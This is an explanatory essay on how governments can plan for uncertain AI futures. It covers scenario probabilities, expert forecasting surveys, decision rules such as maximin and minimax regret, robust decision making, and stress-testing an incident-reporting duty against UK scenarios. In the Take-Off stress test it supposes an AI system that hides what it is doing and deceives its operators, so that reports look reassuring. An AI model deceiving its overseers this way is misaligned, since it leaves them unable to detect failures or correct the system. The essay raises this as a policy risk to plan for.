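Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues designed the newest set of paths for climate models, which has seven members. The highest is lower than both RCP8.5 and RCP8.5's direct successor. The designers judged that emissions as high as those in the older paths had become implausible, given cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emissions trends. This is a judgement about probability, even without a number. RCP8.5 may still have been plausible in 2011, since it looks implausible now partly because governments and companies acted. With AI, outcomes have sometimes come to seem more plausible over time, as something close to superintelligence did to the British office between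 2023 and 2026.

### The argument over probabilities

Assigning probabilities to the scenarios might have prevented the confusion over RCP8.5, but climate researchers had argued about whether to do that too. In 2000 the UN's climate panel published 40 emissions scenarios and declined to say how likely any of them was. The climatologist Stephen Schneider complained in *Nature* the following year that policymakers couldn't judge a danger without some idea of its probability. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, disagreed in the same journal two months later.

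They argued that emissions differ from the things natural scientists usually assign probabilities to. Future emissions depend on choices people haven't made yet, and nobody can run the century several times and count the results. They wanted researchers to study the whole range of outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely.

The same reasoning applies to AI. Neither Hobbs and colleagues nor GO-Science assigns probabilities to its scenarios, and the OECD presents its four scenarios together as a baseline for analysis, with no single one as the baseline. An official might also find it odd to read that a loss of control has a 20% probability when her department's decisions could change that figure.

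Practical evidence also supports this side, because experts' probabilities about AI depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) describes a 2016 survey in which the median date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence was 45 years away. When the researchers asked about AI outperforming people at all jobs, in wording meant to be logically equivalent, the median was 120 years away. The later survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss shows a similar gap, with medians of 2047 and 2116. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one in the previous survey, conducted only a year before, so a planner using the previous date would have had little warning of the change.

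Schneider's answer was that if scenario writers don't supply probabilities, users will, and they will know less about the subject. He seems right. A reader with nothing else to go on might treat all the scenarios or capability levels in a set as equally likely, so the probabilities would depend only on how many the set happened to include. Giving the five British scenarios equal weight would put the chance of the highest level of AI capability at 20%, because only one scenario has it. Giving that set's three capability levels equal weight would make it 33%. Giving each OECD scenario equal weight would make the chance of the fastest one 25%.

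Scenario writers also find it hard to avoid judging probability. GO-Science writes that AI systems will "likely" operate even more autonomously by 2030 than they do now. This forecast gives no number, and readers can interpret "likely" as anything from 55% to 90%.

Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, add that vivid possibilities can make people ignore probabilities altogether. Readers frightened by a scenario tend to treat "this could happen" as "this will probably happen", a habit known as probability neglect. They cite nuclear planning at RAND in 1960, where 90% of war scenarios began with a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Planning for one encouraged hair-trigger alerts, which made an accidental war more likely. They also cite the American "one percent doctrine" of the early 2000s, which treated a 1% chance of a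 serious threat as a certainty and contributed to the hunt for weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.

But Montgomery and Nelson think planners should reason both with probabilities and without them. People round small probabilities down to zero, as American agencies did before September 2001, when they dismissed a plot to use aircraft as weapons as highly unlikely. Experts can also be precise and wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky once gave a 90% chance that human-level AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, with a peak in 2018, and later called this "complete gibberish". Montgomery and Nelson also note that people can still fix on one scenario when no numbers are given, which is close to Schneider's point.

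They call the story of an AI system that destroys humanity to make paperclips "extraordinarily implausible", and think the danger of an AI system deliberately seizing power is more likely. They don't give a probability for either, so a reader can't tell whether they mean one in a hundred or one in a million.

The case for rough probabilities looks stronger when the outcome is mostly outside the reader's control. A British minister can't do much about the worldwide supply of chips, so a range of odds would help her. Grübler and Nakicenovic's objection is strongest for outcomes that depend on what she does. For those outcomes, conditional probabilities make more sense, such as the chance of high unemployment if the government retrains workers and the chance if it doesn't. Planners can also choose between policies without probabilities, using rules that the next section describes.

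### Detailed stories and the futures they stand for

If a path is given a probability, that probability must refer to something well defined. A written scenario describes one storyline with particular events, but it usually stands for a much larger class of similar futures. That class can be far more probable than the storyline itself.

Imagine a story in which investors keep paying for larger clusters of chips, electricity suppliers keep up, Taiwan's exports continue, and AI systems learn to do most coding and then most AI research. A government takes over the leading project, a rival steals its model, and the two countries sign a treaty. That makes eight steps. If each has an 80% chance, and they are independent, the chance of the whole story is

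0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17, or 17%.

Steps in a story are rarely independent, but multiplying their probabilities still works if each 80% is the chance of that step given all the earlier ones. If the writer knows only that each step has an 80% chance on its own, the whole story could have any probability from zero to 80%, depending on how the steps are correlated.

The story is still more likely than its rivals. The chance that one particular step fails and the other seven happen is about 4%. A writer could therefore pick the most likely story and still be wrong five times out of six.

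Adding a detail to a story can only lower its probability or leave it the same, but Montgomery and Nelson note that people often find the more detailed version more likely because the details make it feel coherent. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. A later section covers experiments on whether scenarios inflate people's probability estimates in this way.

The class is much more likely than the story. In the same example, the chance that at least six of the eight steps happen is about 80%. A plan that depends only on the general direction of events could therefore be sensible even though at least one step in the story will probably fail. It also matters which steps fail. The first half of the story still holds if there is no treaty, but if AI systems never learn to do research, the result is a different future.

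A class of scenarios can also include several routes to the same result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) presents the OECD's scenarios as four "broad classes" and lists several ways progress could stall: larger training runs bring diminishing returns, chips or other inputs run short, investment falls sharply, or researchers fail to find major new algorithms. If each of these had an independent 10% chance of stopping progress by itself (an invented figure), the chance of a stall would be 34%. A class can therefore be much more likely than any single route within it.

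Even if a critic shows that *AI 2027* has a tiny chance of coming true as written, AI systems may still be likely to automate AI research by 2030. And a reader who finds the general idea persuasive has no more reason to expect a committee to face the story's particular choice in autumn 2027.

Nobody can simply attach percentages to the British scenarios. For the probabilities to add up to 100%, the scenarios must not overlap and must together cover every possible outcome, but GO-Science hasn't defined where one ends and another begins.

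### What do experts think of slow, moderate and rapid progress?

The Forecasting Research Institute avoided the problem of borders by asking which of three descriptions would fit best. In its slow scenario for 2030, AI is a widely useful assistant but does not transform society. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, compresses years of research into days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. The moderate scenario lies between them. The answers can add up to 100% because, for every future, one of the three descriptions fits best.

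Murphy and colleagues gathered the answers in the first wave of LEAP in summer 2025. The panel of 339 experts includes computer scientists, economists, and people from AI companies and policy organisations. The answers averaged 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. The institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, presented the 23% as the chance of a rapid scenario.

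It wasn't quite that. As a blogger explained (titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*), the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to recognise it if it happens, and 20% to call progress rapid even if it isn't. The share she should expect to choose "rapid" is

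0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 0.36, or 36%.

Under the same assumptions, an expert who answered 23% would believe rapid progress had only about a 4% chance. If she instead expected the panel to be unanimous and right, 23% would be her own estimate of that chance.

The institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It asked this odd question because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, but researchers can count the panel's answers and score the forecasts against them. titotal accepted that this was useful and suggested asking for the plain probability as well. The existing result is hard to correct because some respondents probably gave the plain probability instead. One of them, an experienced forecaster, said that he had.

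A newer survey avoids most of this difficulty. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), people gave the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match in 2030. The scenario descriptions are similar to LEAP's. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate one, AI can do almost all such jobs of up to five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable at it as people are today.

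| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2025 (expected share of the panel) | 28% | 49% | 23% |
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The last three rows are from the newer survey, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. It included 69 economists, 38 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. The moderate figures for LEAP and the superforecasters are 100% minus the figures for the other two scenarios.

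Economists rated the middle path most likely, superforecasters ranked it second, and the public rated it about as likely as slow progress. None of these groups gave it more than a 50% chance. Its lead among economists also depends on how the survey's designers divided the scenarios. If they had split the middle path into two equally likely scenarios, each would have had about 24%, and the same economists' forecasts would have put slow progress first.

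The label "slow" also understates the progress in LEAP's lowest scenario, which includes dishwasher robots. LEAP had no equivalent of the OECD's Progress Stalls scenario, so respondents who expected a stall had to choose the slow scenario as the nearest option. One critic thought this scenario was so ambitious that offering it as the lowest option could have pulled everyone's answers upwards.

Respondents disagreed more than the averages suggest. Among the 52 people from AI companies and policy organisations in the newer survey, the middle half of the answers for slow progress ranged from 16.5% to 60%. The sample also may not represent the field. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts and kept the answers of 121. Weighting the economists' answers to correct for experience and region made little difference, but it can't show what people who didn't respond think.

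More accurate probabilities for the three scenarios would also not settle the larger disagreement about AI's economic effects. Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about the long-run economy was mostly over what very capable AI would do to it, and less over how soon such AI would arrive. The median economist expects the American economy to grow by 3.5% a year in the late 2040s if AI progress is rapid, compared with 2.5% across all scenarios, but thinks anything from 1% to 7% is possible in the rapid case.

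Survey probabilities should also be dated, because forecasts can change within months. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, by spring 2026 the most common view among LEAP's superforecasters was that AI would matter as much by 2040 as a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Nine months earlier, the most common view was that it would matter as much as a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards.

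Another way to ask about likelihood is to fix the scenario and let the date vary. Gruetzemacher and colleagues did this for five scenarios at three AI conferences in 2018. For AI systems that could together do 90% of the tasks people are paid for, the median answers were a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 25 and 90% within 50. This format needs no middle category, and it shows how unsure people are about timing. But respondents can't use it to say that AI will stop improving for good. Fifteen of the 164 people who completed the survey gave dates more than 5,000 years away for at least one scenario, which the researchers read as "never".

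### Using forecasts to shape scenarios

In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues take a middle course between the two camps, advising the use of forecasts to structure scenarios. Defence planners already approach a possible war over Taiwan this way. They may disagree about its probability, but they prepare for it because it is plausible, serious and hard to handle at short notice.

The report also explains that officials often ignore forecasts because learning that an event has a 20% chance doesn't tell them whether they can change those odds. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend conditional questions, such as how the outlook would change under a different investment or diplomatic strategy. Some forecasters have started to ask related questions. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, LEAP's panellists estimated several dangers separately for different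 speeds of AI progress.

Language models drafted most of the report, so it is better to judge its advice by the reasons given than to treat it as the testimony of four experts. Those reasons are mostly good, but many futures are "plausible, serious and hard to handle", and a ministry with a limited budget still has to leave some of them out.

Rough probabilities can help with that. In the newer survey, the economists, the superforecasters and the public put the chance of rapid progress between 12.6% and 18.1%. A government that accepted those figures would have no excuse for leaving rapid progress out of its plans, since ministries routinely prepare for pandemics and floods that are less likely. It also couldn't justify planning only for moderate progress, because all three groups put the chance that this scenario would describe 2030 below 50%.

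## Which rules turn a set of futures into a choice?

A minister with three options and three possible futures has to choose even if nobody can tell her how likely each future is. Decision theorists have several rules for this, most of them from around 1950, and each takes only a few minutes to apply by hand. The rules often give different answers, and applying them all to one example shows why.

In the example, the minister can act later, waiting for clear evidence of harm before she regulates AI. She can take full action now by licensing developers and limiting the largest training runs. Or she can take staged action by hiring technical staff, testing the leading systems and drafting stricter rules, but bringing those rules into force only if she needs them. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes a similar strategy, in which governments avoid overregulating AI in the short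 term while they build their capacity to act.

The values in this table are invented. Zero means that the country ends up no better or worse off than today.

| Option | Progress stalls | Progress continues | Fast progress with a safety failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act later | 10 | 5 | −20 |
| Staged action | 7 | 6 | −6 |
| Full action now | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Acting later works best if progress stalls, because businesses get the benefits of existing AI without the cost of new rules. Full action prevents the safety failure but also most of the gains.

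### Six rules and three answers

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) describe the usual procedure in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. The planner first drops any dominated option, meaning one that is never better than some other option and is worse in at least one future. This eliminates none of the three options here, since each is the best in some future. There is no agreed method for choosing among the options that remain. Dominitz and Manski quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who wrote in a 1967 textbook that "situations in which a best decision rule exists are rare and uninteresting".

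Under maximin, the most cautious rule, the planner takes the option whose worst value is highest, which here is full action. The statistician Abraham Wald studied this rule in a 1950 book. A planner using maximax instead compares only the best values, and so acts later in the hope of getting 10.

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a compromise. The planner chooses a weight a between 0 and 1, then scores each option as a times its best value plus (1 − a) times its worst. The scores are then 30a − 20 for acting later, 13a − 6 for staged action and 3a for full action. Full action scores highest if a is below 0.60, staged action if a is between 0.60 and about 0.82, and acting later if a is higher. The weight describes the planner's optimism and not anything about AI, so two ministers with the same evidence can reach different decisions without either making a mistake.

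The equal-weights rule goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If planners have no reason to think one future is more likely than another, they treat all of them as equally likely and compare each option's average result. Staged action has the highest average.

Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951 in a review of Wald's book, where he criticised maximin as too pessimistic. The regret of an option in a given future is how far its value falls short of the best value any option achieves in that future. If there is a safety failure, for example, acting later gives −20 and full action gives 0, so the regret of acting later is 20. The planner chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. Across the three futures, acting later has regrets of 0, 1 and 20, staged action has 3, 0 and 6, and full action has 10, 3 and 0. The planner therefore chooses staged action,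 whose largest regret is 6.

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out that people sometimes confuse this rule with maximin. The two agree only in special cases, such as when the best available value is the same in every future. Regret is then that fixed value minus the value of the option, so the option with the smallest maximum regret also has the highest worst-case value.

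Expected value is the only one of the six rules that requires the planner to supply probabilities, because it weights the value in each future by that future's probability.

In the next table, w(c, s) is the value of option c in future s, P(s) is the probability of that future, and n is the number of futures. The best score in each row is in bold.

| Rule | Score of option c | Act later | Staged action | Full action now |
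|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Smallest w(c, s) | −20 | −6 | **0** |
| Maximax | Largest w(c, s) | **10** | 7 | 3 |
| Hurwicz, with a = 0.7 | a × largest w(c, s) + (1 − a) × smallest w(c, s) | 1 | **3.1** | 2.1 |
| Equal weights | Sum of w(c, s) over all s, divided by n | −1.7 | **2.3** | 1 |
| Minimax regret (lowest score wins) | Largest value of [best w in s − w(c, s)] | 20 | **6** | 10 |
| Expected value, with a 20% chance of failure and 40% for each other future | Sum of P(s) × w(c, s) | 2 | **4** | 1.2 |

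Staged action wins four of the six rows, but that count shouldn't settle the choice, because someone who likes caution could add more cautious rules to the list. Dominitz and Manski stress that decision theory doesn't establish which rule is the most intelligent. A planner has to defend the choice of rule on other grounds.

### Choosing without an agreed probability

Expected value seems useless to a minister whose advisers can't agree on the chance of a safety failure. But she may not need an exact figure. Call the chance p, and divide the rest equally between the other two futures. The expected values are:

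- **Act later:** 7.5 − 27.5p
- **Staged action:** 6.5 − 12.5p
- **Full action now:** 1.5 − 1.5p

Acting later is best if p is below about 7%, and full action is best if p is above about 45%. In between, staged action has the highest expected value. One adviser might put the chance of a safety failure at 10% and another at 40%, but both should recommend staged action, so the minister can decide without waiting for them to agree.

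The equal division of the rest is also a guess, and she can test it in the same way. If all the remaining probability goes to a stall, staged action is best when p is between about 18% and 54%. If it all goes to continued progress, staged action is best when p is between zero and 33%. So for any p between about 18% and 33%, staged action is best however the rest is divided.

The values in the table matter more. Suppose the safety failure is five times as bad, so that it subtracts 100 points after acting later and 30 after staged action, while full action still prevents it. With the equal division restored, staged action is best only from about 1.4% to 14%. The advisers then disagree again, because the one at 10% should still choose staged action and the one at 40% should choose full action.

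Planners can also get the values wrong in a predictable direction. Sarma and colleagues examine the common argument that governments should prepare early for very capable AI because being unprepared would do more harm than preparing too soon. A safety failure would cause visible harm that is easy to attribute, while the harm from premature rules is spread out and slow to appear. For example, compliance costs favour large companies over start-ups, and nobody can count the research that never happened. A planner who leaves out these harms underestimates the downside of full action. Sarma and colleagues warn that the argument could justify almost any amount of precautionary spending if taken far enough.

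### How easily do the answers change?

Maximin judges each option only by its worst outcome. If staged action were worth 1,000 in each of the first two futures and −1 in the third, a planner using maximin would still take full action, giving up a large gain to avoid losing one point. This is hard to defend as a general policy, but easier when the worst outcome is something like extinction and choosing the safest option means giving up little.

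Minimax regret has a stranger weakness, because its choice can depend on an option that nobody would take. None of the rules that work without probabilities would select a worldwide halt to AI development with values of −15, −10 and 5. But adding the halt to the table raises the best available value after fast progress from 0 to 5, which increases every other option's regret in that future by 5. The largest regret of staged action rises from 6 to 11, while that of full action stays at 10 because it comes from the future in which progress stalls. Under minimax regret, the minister should therefore switch from staged action to full action, even though she has rejected the halt.

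A defender of the rule could reply that the halt shows how much there was to gain, so her regret ought to be larger. That is a fair point if a worldwide halt is feasible, but an official could also change the decision by listing a halt that isn't. None of the other rules has this problem, because the score they give an option doesn't depend on the alternatives.

Equal weights have a similar problem, because the choice can depend on how the futures are divided. Suppose someone splits the safety failure into two futures, one sudden and one gradual, with the same values as before. Two of the four futures are now failures. The average falls to 0.25 for staged action and 0.75 for full action, so the rule now favours full action, although nothing about AI has changed. Duplicating a future does not affect the choice under maximin, maximax, Hurwicz's rule or minimax regret.

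Leaving out a future affects nearly all the rules. If the safety failure is left out, full action is worse than either other option in both remaining futures, so a planner would drop it at the first step. Maximin then favours staged action, while equal weights and minimax regret favour acting later. Dominitz and Manski warn that a planner who considers too few possibilities will wrongly treat some options as dominated. They also warn against the opposite mistake of ignoring credible information and keeping every conceivable future on the list.

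The British scenarios of 2026 omit a future in which people control extremely capable AI. If the table included that future, with values of 30, 14 and 2, equal weights would then favour acting later, while minimax regret would still favour staged action and maximin would still favour full action. Officials who apply any of these rules to a published set of scenarios should therefore first ask what its writers left out, and why.

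### Minimax regret applied to AI

At least one recent study, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), has used minimax regret for an AI policy question. In its model, a regulator decides how an AI company divides its computing power among customers, research that makes AI more capable, and research that makes it safer. The company starts with 45% for customers, 50% for capability research and 5% for safety. The regulator wants to reduce the chance of catastrophe, but must limit how much service customers lose and can't delay any advance by more than 12 months.

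The regulator doesn't know how well safety research works. Gan lists 13 possibilities, which differ in things such as how productive the research is, whether its results carry over to stronger systems, and whether it speeds up capability research as a side effect. For each possibility, he finds the fixed division of computing power that would be best if the regulator knew it was true. The regret of any other division is how much it raises the chance of catastrophe compared with the best one. He selects the division whose largest regret across the 13 possibilities is smallest.

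In the ten of the 13 where safety research does not speed up capabilities, the division selected under Gan's main limit on lost services is within 0.15 percentage points of the informed choice. The other three cause nearly all the regret. If customers can immediately use the computing power freed when capability research is finished, the largest regret is 5.9 points. Knowing in advance whether safety research speeds up capabilities would eliminate this regret, but knowing whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it. Calculating regret can therefore show which questions are worth answering before a decision, which may be more useful than the recommended division itself.

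A small regret doesn't mean a small risk. In one of the 13 possibilities, danger continues after the period of rapid progress, and the selected division leaves a 99.25% chance of catastrophe. The regret can still be small because the alternatives are almost as bad. Gan also assumes the underlying dangers instead of estimating them, using a 75% chance of catastrophe if nothing changes and 25% as a lower case. The model is therefore better evidence about how the rule works than about how a real company should divide its chips.

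### Robust decision making

These rules work for tables that fit on a page, but AI scenarios soon produce larger ones. The research group Convergence Analysis thinks people can judge a strategy by hand across about four to six variables at most. It gives the example of a study of European competition law by Hua and Belfield, in which the variables produced 486 combinations. A study by Kilian and colleagues had 14 variables and more than 15 million combinations. Hua and Belfield judged the law against most of their variables one at a time, which can miss effects that appear only when variables combine. For instance, fast progress might be worse than slow progress if AI is hard to control, but better if AI is easy to control.

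Robust decision making hands this work to a computer. In 2003, Lempert, Popper and Bankes, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, proposed that planners examine a vast range of plausible futures and look for near-term strategies that hold up across them. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, explains that the purpose of the computing is to make better decisions, not better predictions. The procedure is a loop:

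1. Planners propose a policy and say what would count as failure.
2. A computer runs the policy through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with different assumptions.
3. The planners search the results for the conditions under which the policy fails.
4. They revise the policy to deal with those conditions, and run it again.

An ordinary scenario exercise starts with scenarios and then tests policies against them, but here the important scenarios come at the end, as descriptions of the conditions that would make a particular policy fail.

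Suppose, in another invented example, that the minister wants to test staged action this way. The stricter rules take between 3 and 18 months to come into force, and the government gets between 3 and 24 months' warning of a dangerous AI system, both in steps of three months. Computing power can grow at any of five rates. That makes 6 × 8 × 5 = 240 futures. The policy fails if the rules take longer to come into force than the warning lasts, which happens in 75 of them.

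The analyst then looks for a simple description of the failures. The growth rate makes no difference in this model. The policy fails in every future where the rules take a year or more and the warning is nine months or less. This description covers 45 of the 75 failures. A looser one would cover more of them but also include some successes. Programs can do this search, which Lempert and others call scenario discovery.

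One revision would be for parliament to pass the stricter rules in advance and leave only their activation to the minister. The rules might then never take more than six months to come into force, and the number of failures would fall from 75 to 25. In all 25 the warning is only three months, so a faster procedure would prevent them only if it took three months or less. The minister can now ask her experts about something much narrower than the future of AI: how likely a dangerous system is to arrive with so little warning, and whether more testing would give her longer.

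The fall from 75 failures to 25 would mean a fall in risk from 31% to 10% only if all 240 futures were equally likely, and assuming that brings back the problems of the equal-weights rule. The count also depends on which futures the analyst tests, so trying more values for short warnings would produce more failures. The description of the failures is more useful than the count, because people can argue about whether those conditions are likely enough to matter. The method still needs a probability, but planners can wait to estimate it until they know which one they need.

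The method also requires a model that connects policies with outcomes. Water planners can use models of rivers and rainfall, but no comparable model for AI has general support. Analysts could test a policy in several rival models, and *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) makes using multiple models a main part of the approach. A policy that worked in all of them would be reassuring, though it could still fail if they all left out the same important factor.

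Nobody appears to have taken an actual AI policy through the whole loop yet. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that somebody should, because plans that rely on one forecast tend to end in overconfidence or in deadlock over the assumptions. He doesn't run any policy through a model himself. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) found no systematic simulation of regulatory effects in the major AI governance frameworks. The European Union, for example, prepared its AI Act with consultations, an impact assessment and legal analysis, but did not simulate how companies might restructure to avoid the "high-risk" category. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes a framework for public institutions meant to work across different paths to 2030, but it is untested.

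### Adaptive pathways

The invented table treats the minister's decision as final, although in practice she can change course. In 2013, Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues designed a method that plans for such changes, called dynamic adaptive policy pathways, and developed it using Dutch water management. A dyke or a pumping station works only up to a certain sea level or river flow. Planners work out that limit for each measure, and which other measures could take over when it is reached. They draw these options like an underground railway map, where each line is a measure and each interchange is a chance to switch. Some measures last for a century, while others last only a short time or leave no other measure to switch to.

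The limit is a condition rather than a date, so planners can agree that a dyke can handle another 50 centimetres of sea-level rise even if they disagree about when that rise will happen. They then use scenarios to estimate a range of dates when the sea could reach that level.

The same reasoning works for AI. Suppose that voluntary safety tests are good enough until AI systems reach a time horizon of 50 hours at 80% success, and that a compulsory regime would take 18 months to set up. Both figures are invented, but the OECD's rules for its four curves give the dates:

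| OECD scenario | Voluntary tests stop being enough | Latest start on compulsory tests |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Never | Never |
| Slows | 2035 | Late 2033 |
| Continues | August 2029 | February 2028 |
| Accelerates | August 2028 | February 2027 |

A minister looking at this table in October 2026 needs to have the legislation ready within about four months in case progress is accelerating. She can do this without deciding which curve progress will follow, and she can still decide not to use the legislation. If it takes little work to prepare, this is an easy way to stay able to respond.

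It would be hard, however, to tell when the limit is approaching. A 50-hour horizon at 80% success corresponds to roughly 250 hours at 50%, far beyond the 16 hours that METR can measure reliably. The minister would have to choose a sign that appears earlier or pay for better tests, whereas Dutch planners can use tide gauges, which still work when the sea is high.

A pathway also has to remain open. If she delays and a few companies become too powerful to regulate, she may no longer be able to take full action. Staged action is attractive largely because it keeps the other two options available, which a table with one number in each cell can easily leave out. But repeated preparation costs money, and governments that can always postpone a decision may do so until it is too late. No complete map of such pathways seems to exist for AI policy.

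### Which rule suits which kind of uncertainty?

The best rule depends on how much people know. When a single forecast is good enough to plan on, the planner can choose the best option for that future. When there is a short list of outcomes and a reliable record of how often each occurs, the natural rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, since a government that makes many such decisions will do well on average. A ministry that insures public buildings against fire is in this position.

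When the outcomes have no agreed probabilities, calculating the thresholds is a sensible first step. If every credible estimate falls between them, as with the advisers who said 10% and 40%, the disagreement about probability doesn't need to be settled before choosing. If the estimates fall on both sides of a threshold, minimax regret is a reasonable way to limit the damage from a wrong guess, provided that every option on the list could actually be chosen. Robust decision making is worth the effort when there are too many variables for a table and there is at least a rough model of how they interact.

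True ambiguity is harder because planners can't fill in the table at all, and they can't use minimax regret without knowing what the options are worth. The strongest case is then for small steps that keep other options open. Maximin can be justified if one outcome is irreversible and far worse than the rest, and if avoiding it doesn't create an equally bad disaster.

AI policy involves several of these kinds of decisions, so a government need not use one rule for everything. Sarma and colleagues separate investments that are useful no matter when very capable AI arrives, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems, from measures that make sense only on certain timelines, such as strict safety requirements in the near term. The rules mostly lead to the same choice on the investments, so the minister can go ahead with them. She should save the harder analysis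 for the measures that depend on the timeline, where a wrong assumption could be harmful.

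## How do governments test policies against AI scenarios?

Officials can also test a policy without calculation by discussing how it would fare in a set of written scenarios. GO-Science recommends three exercises for its 2026 scenarios. Stress testing starts with a draft policy, backcasting starts with a future that people want, and shock testing starts with a surprise event.

A hypothetical policy shows how they differ. Suppose ministers want to require companies to report serious AI incidents. Any company that develops an advanced AI system or offers one in Britain would have 72 hours to tell a government office if the system caused a death, disrupted an essential service or acted outside its operators' control.

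### Stress testing

In a stress test, officials test the draft policy against all five scenarios. They ask which features of each scenario would help or hinder the policy, how well it would work, and who would gain or lose. They then decide what to start, stop or change today, giving priority to changes that help in more than one scenario. Finally, they revise the strategy, stating its assumptions and the points at which it may need to change.

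| Scenario | What helps the reporting duty | Where it struggles |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | People still step in often, so they notice faults | Serious incidents are rare, and ministers may cut the office's budget |
| Open Frontier | Outages are visible to everyone | Nobody oversees a downloaded model, and criminals don't file reports |
| Augmented Growth | Allies share safety standards | Checking whether other countries comply is difficult |
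| Transformation Economy | Only two companies control the leading systems | Both are American, and few people watch the systems at work |
| Take-Off | A single American partnership controls the leading systems | The most dangerous system hides what it is doing |

The result in the Take-Off scenario is worse than a simple failure. The AI system is deceiving its operators, so incidents look isolated and fixes seem to work. The office would receive prompt, reassuring reports, which might make ministers feel safer than they would have felt without them.

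Two changes would help in several scenarios. Ministers could extend the duty to organisations that use AI, such as hospitals and banks, which would catch some incidents involving downloaded models. They could also require automatic logs that inspectors can read, which would reduce the reliance on somebody noticing a fault. Britain could make the first change on its own, but it would need American cooperation to inspect systems that run in the United States.

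The entries in the table are judgements, and another team might fill it in differently. The exercise also doesn't determine how much a failure in Take-Off should count against success in other scenarios. Ministers need one of the decision rules from the previous section for that.

### Backcasting

In backcasting, officials describe the future they want in 2030 and work back to the present, asking at each stage what would have to happen first. They separate the steps the UK controls from those it can only influence, and look for steps that would work in several scenarios. The exercise produces a shared vision for 2030 and a roadmap. GO-Science recommends it as a way to look beyond immediate concerns.

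Suppose the goal is for allied countries to learn of a serious AI failure within days and fix it before it happens again. For that to be routine in 2030, Britain and its allies would have to start exchanging reports in 2029 and agree on a common format in 2028. British negotiators would have a stronger case with a full year of Britain's own reports, so Britain would need to collect them from January 2027. Parliament is unlikely to pass a law by then, so the first step is a voluntary scheme.

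The stress test didn't reveal this problem because it started from a duty already in force. The roadmap has a different weakness, which is that it depends on allies agreeing, and global cooperation has the lowest possible score in both the Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios. The voluntary scheme and the staff to read the reports would be worth having in any of the five scenarios.

### Shock testing

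For a shock test, officials imagine an unexpected development and ask what it would do to their policy. GO-Science distinguishes three kinds.

| Kind of shock | GO-Science's example | The reporting duty |
|---|---|---|
| A policy that people expect to work fails | AI systems pass agreed safety checks that can't cover every use of a general system | Companies report on time but can't explain what went wrong |
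| A trend that people expect to continue stops | The big technology companies lose the lead and don't catch up | A small developer takes the lead, but the duty covers only large ones |
| Something happens that nobody expected | Every country supports the same safety standards | An international system makes the British one redundant |

Officials then ask whether the shock would make some scenarios more likely, how it would change conditions in their sector, and what preparation would help. The exercise should produce a list of weaknesses and some contingency plans. Here, the small developer suggests that ministers define the duty by what a system can do rather than by the company's size.

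GO-Science describes these shocks as low-probability, high-impact events, but that fits only some of them. Government policies often fail, so officials shouldn't treat the failure of their own as very unlikely. The example of worldwide agreement is useful because a policy can also be unprepared for good news.

### The health department's version

The Department of Health and Social Care has done more with GO-Science's scenarios than use them in a workshop. It adapted them to health and social care to find weak points in its current strategies and identify actions that would work in several futures.

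The department began by treating high AI capability as given. It reasoned that the strategic question was how the British system would deploy advanced AI, govern it and capture its value, and not whether such AI would exist. It then gave four of the other uncertainties a meaning for health and care:

- **Access** became whether the system has the infrastructure and skills to use AI at scale, and whom it would depend on.
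- **Security** became whether the rules can manage risk without making Britain less competitive.
- **Adoption** became how deeply AI is built into the system, and whether that builds British capability or ties the system to a supplier's platform.
- **Global cooperation** became whether Britain builds or buys its AI, and how much say it has over international standards.

Labour displacement, the sixth uncertainty in the 2026 set, isn't on the department's list, although it did examine effects on the workforce.

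The department then kept three of the five scenarios: Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It extended each further into the future to put the system under more extreme conditions. To compare them, it asked the same questions about each, first on readiness, sovereignty and competitive position, then on the health system, the care system, patients, staff and equity.

Finally, it interviewed people from the AI sector, clinicians, regulators, academics, officials and outside experts. The interviewers asked whether the scenarios were credible and complete, and what opportunities and threats each would bring. Analysts anonymised the transcripts, sorted the answers by theme and revised the scenarios.

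#### What did it lose by dropping the slow futures?

The department removed more than slow technical progress when it dropped Slow Burn and Open Frontier. The table compares GO-Science's scores across all five scenarios with its scores across the three the department kept.

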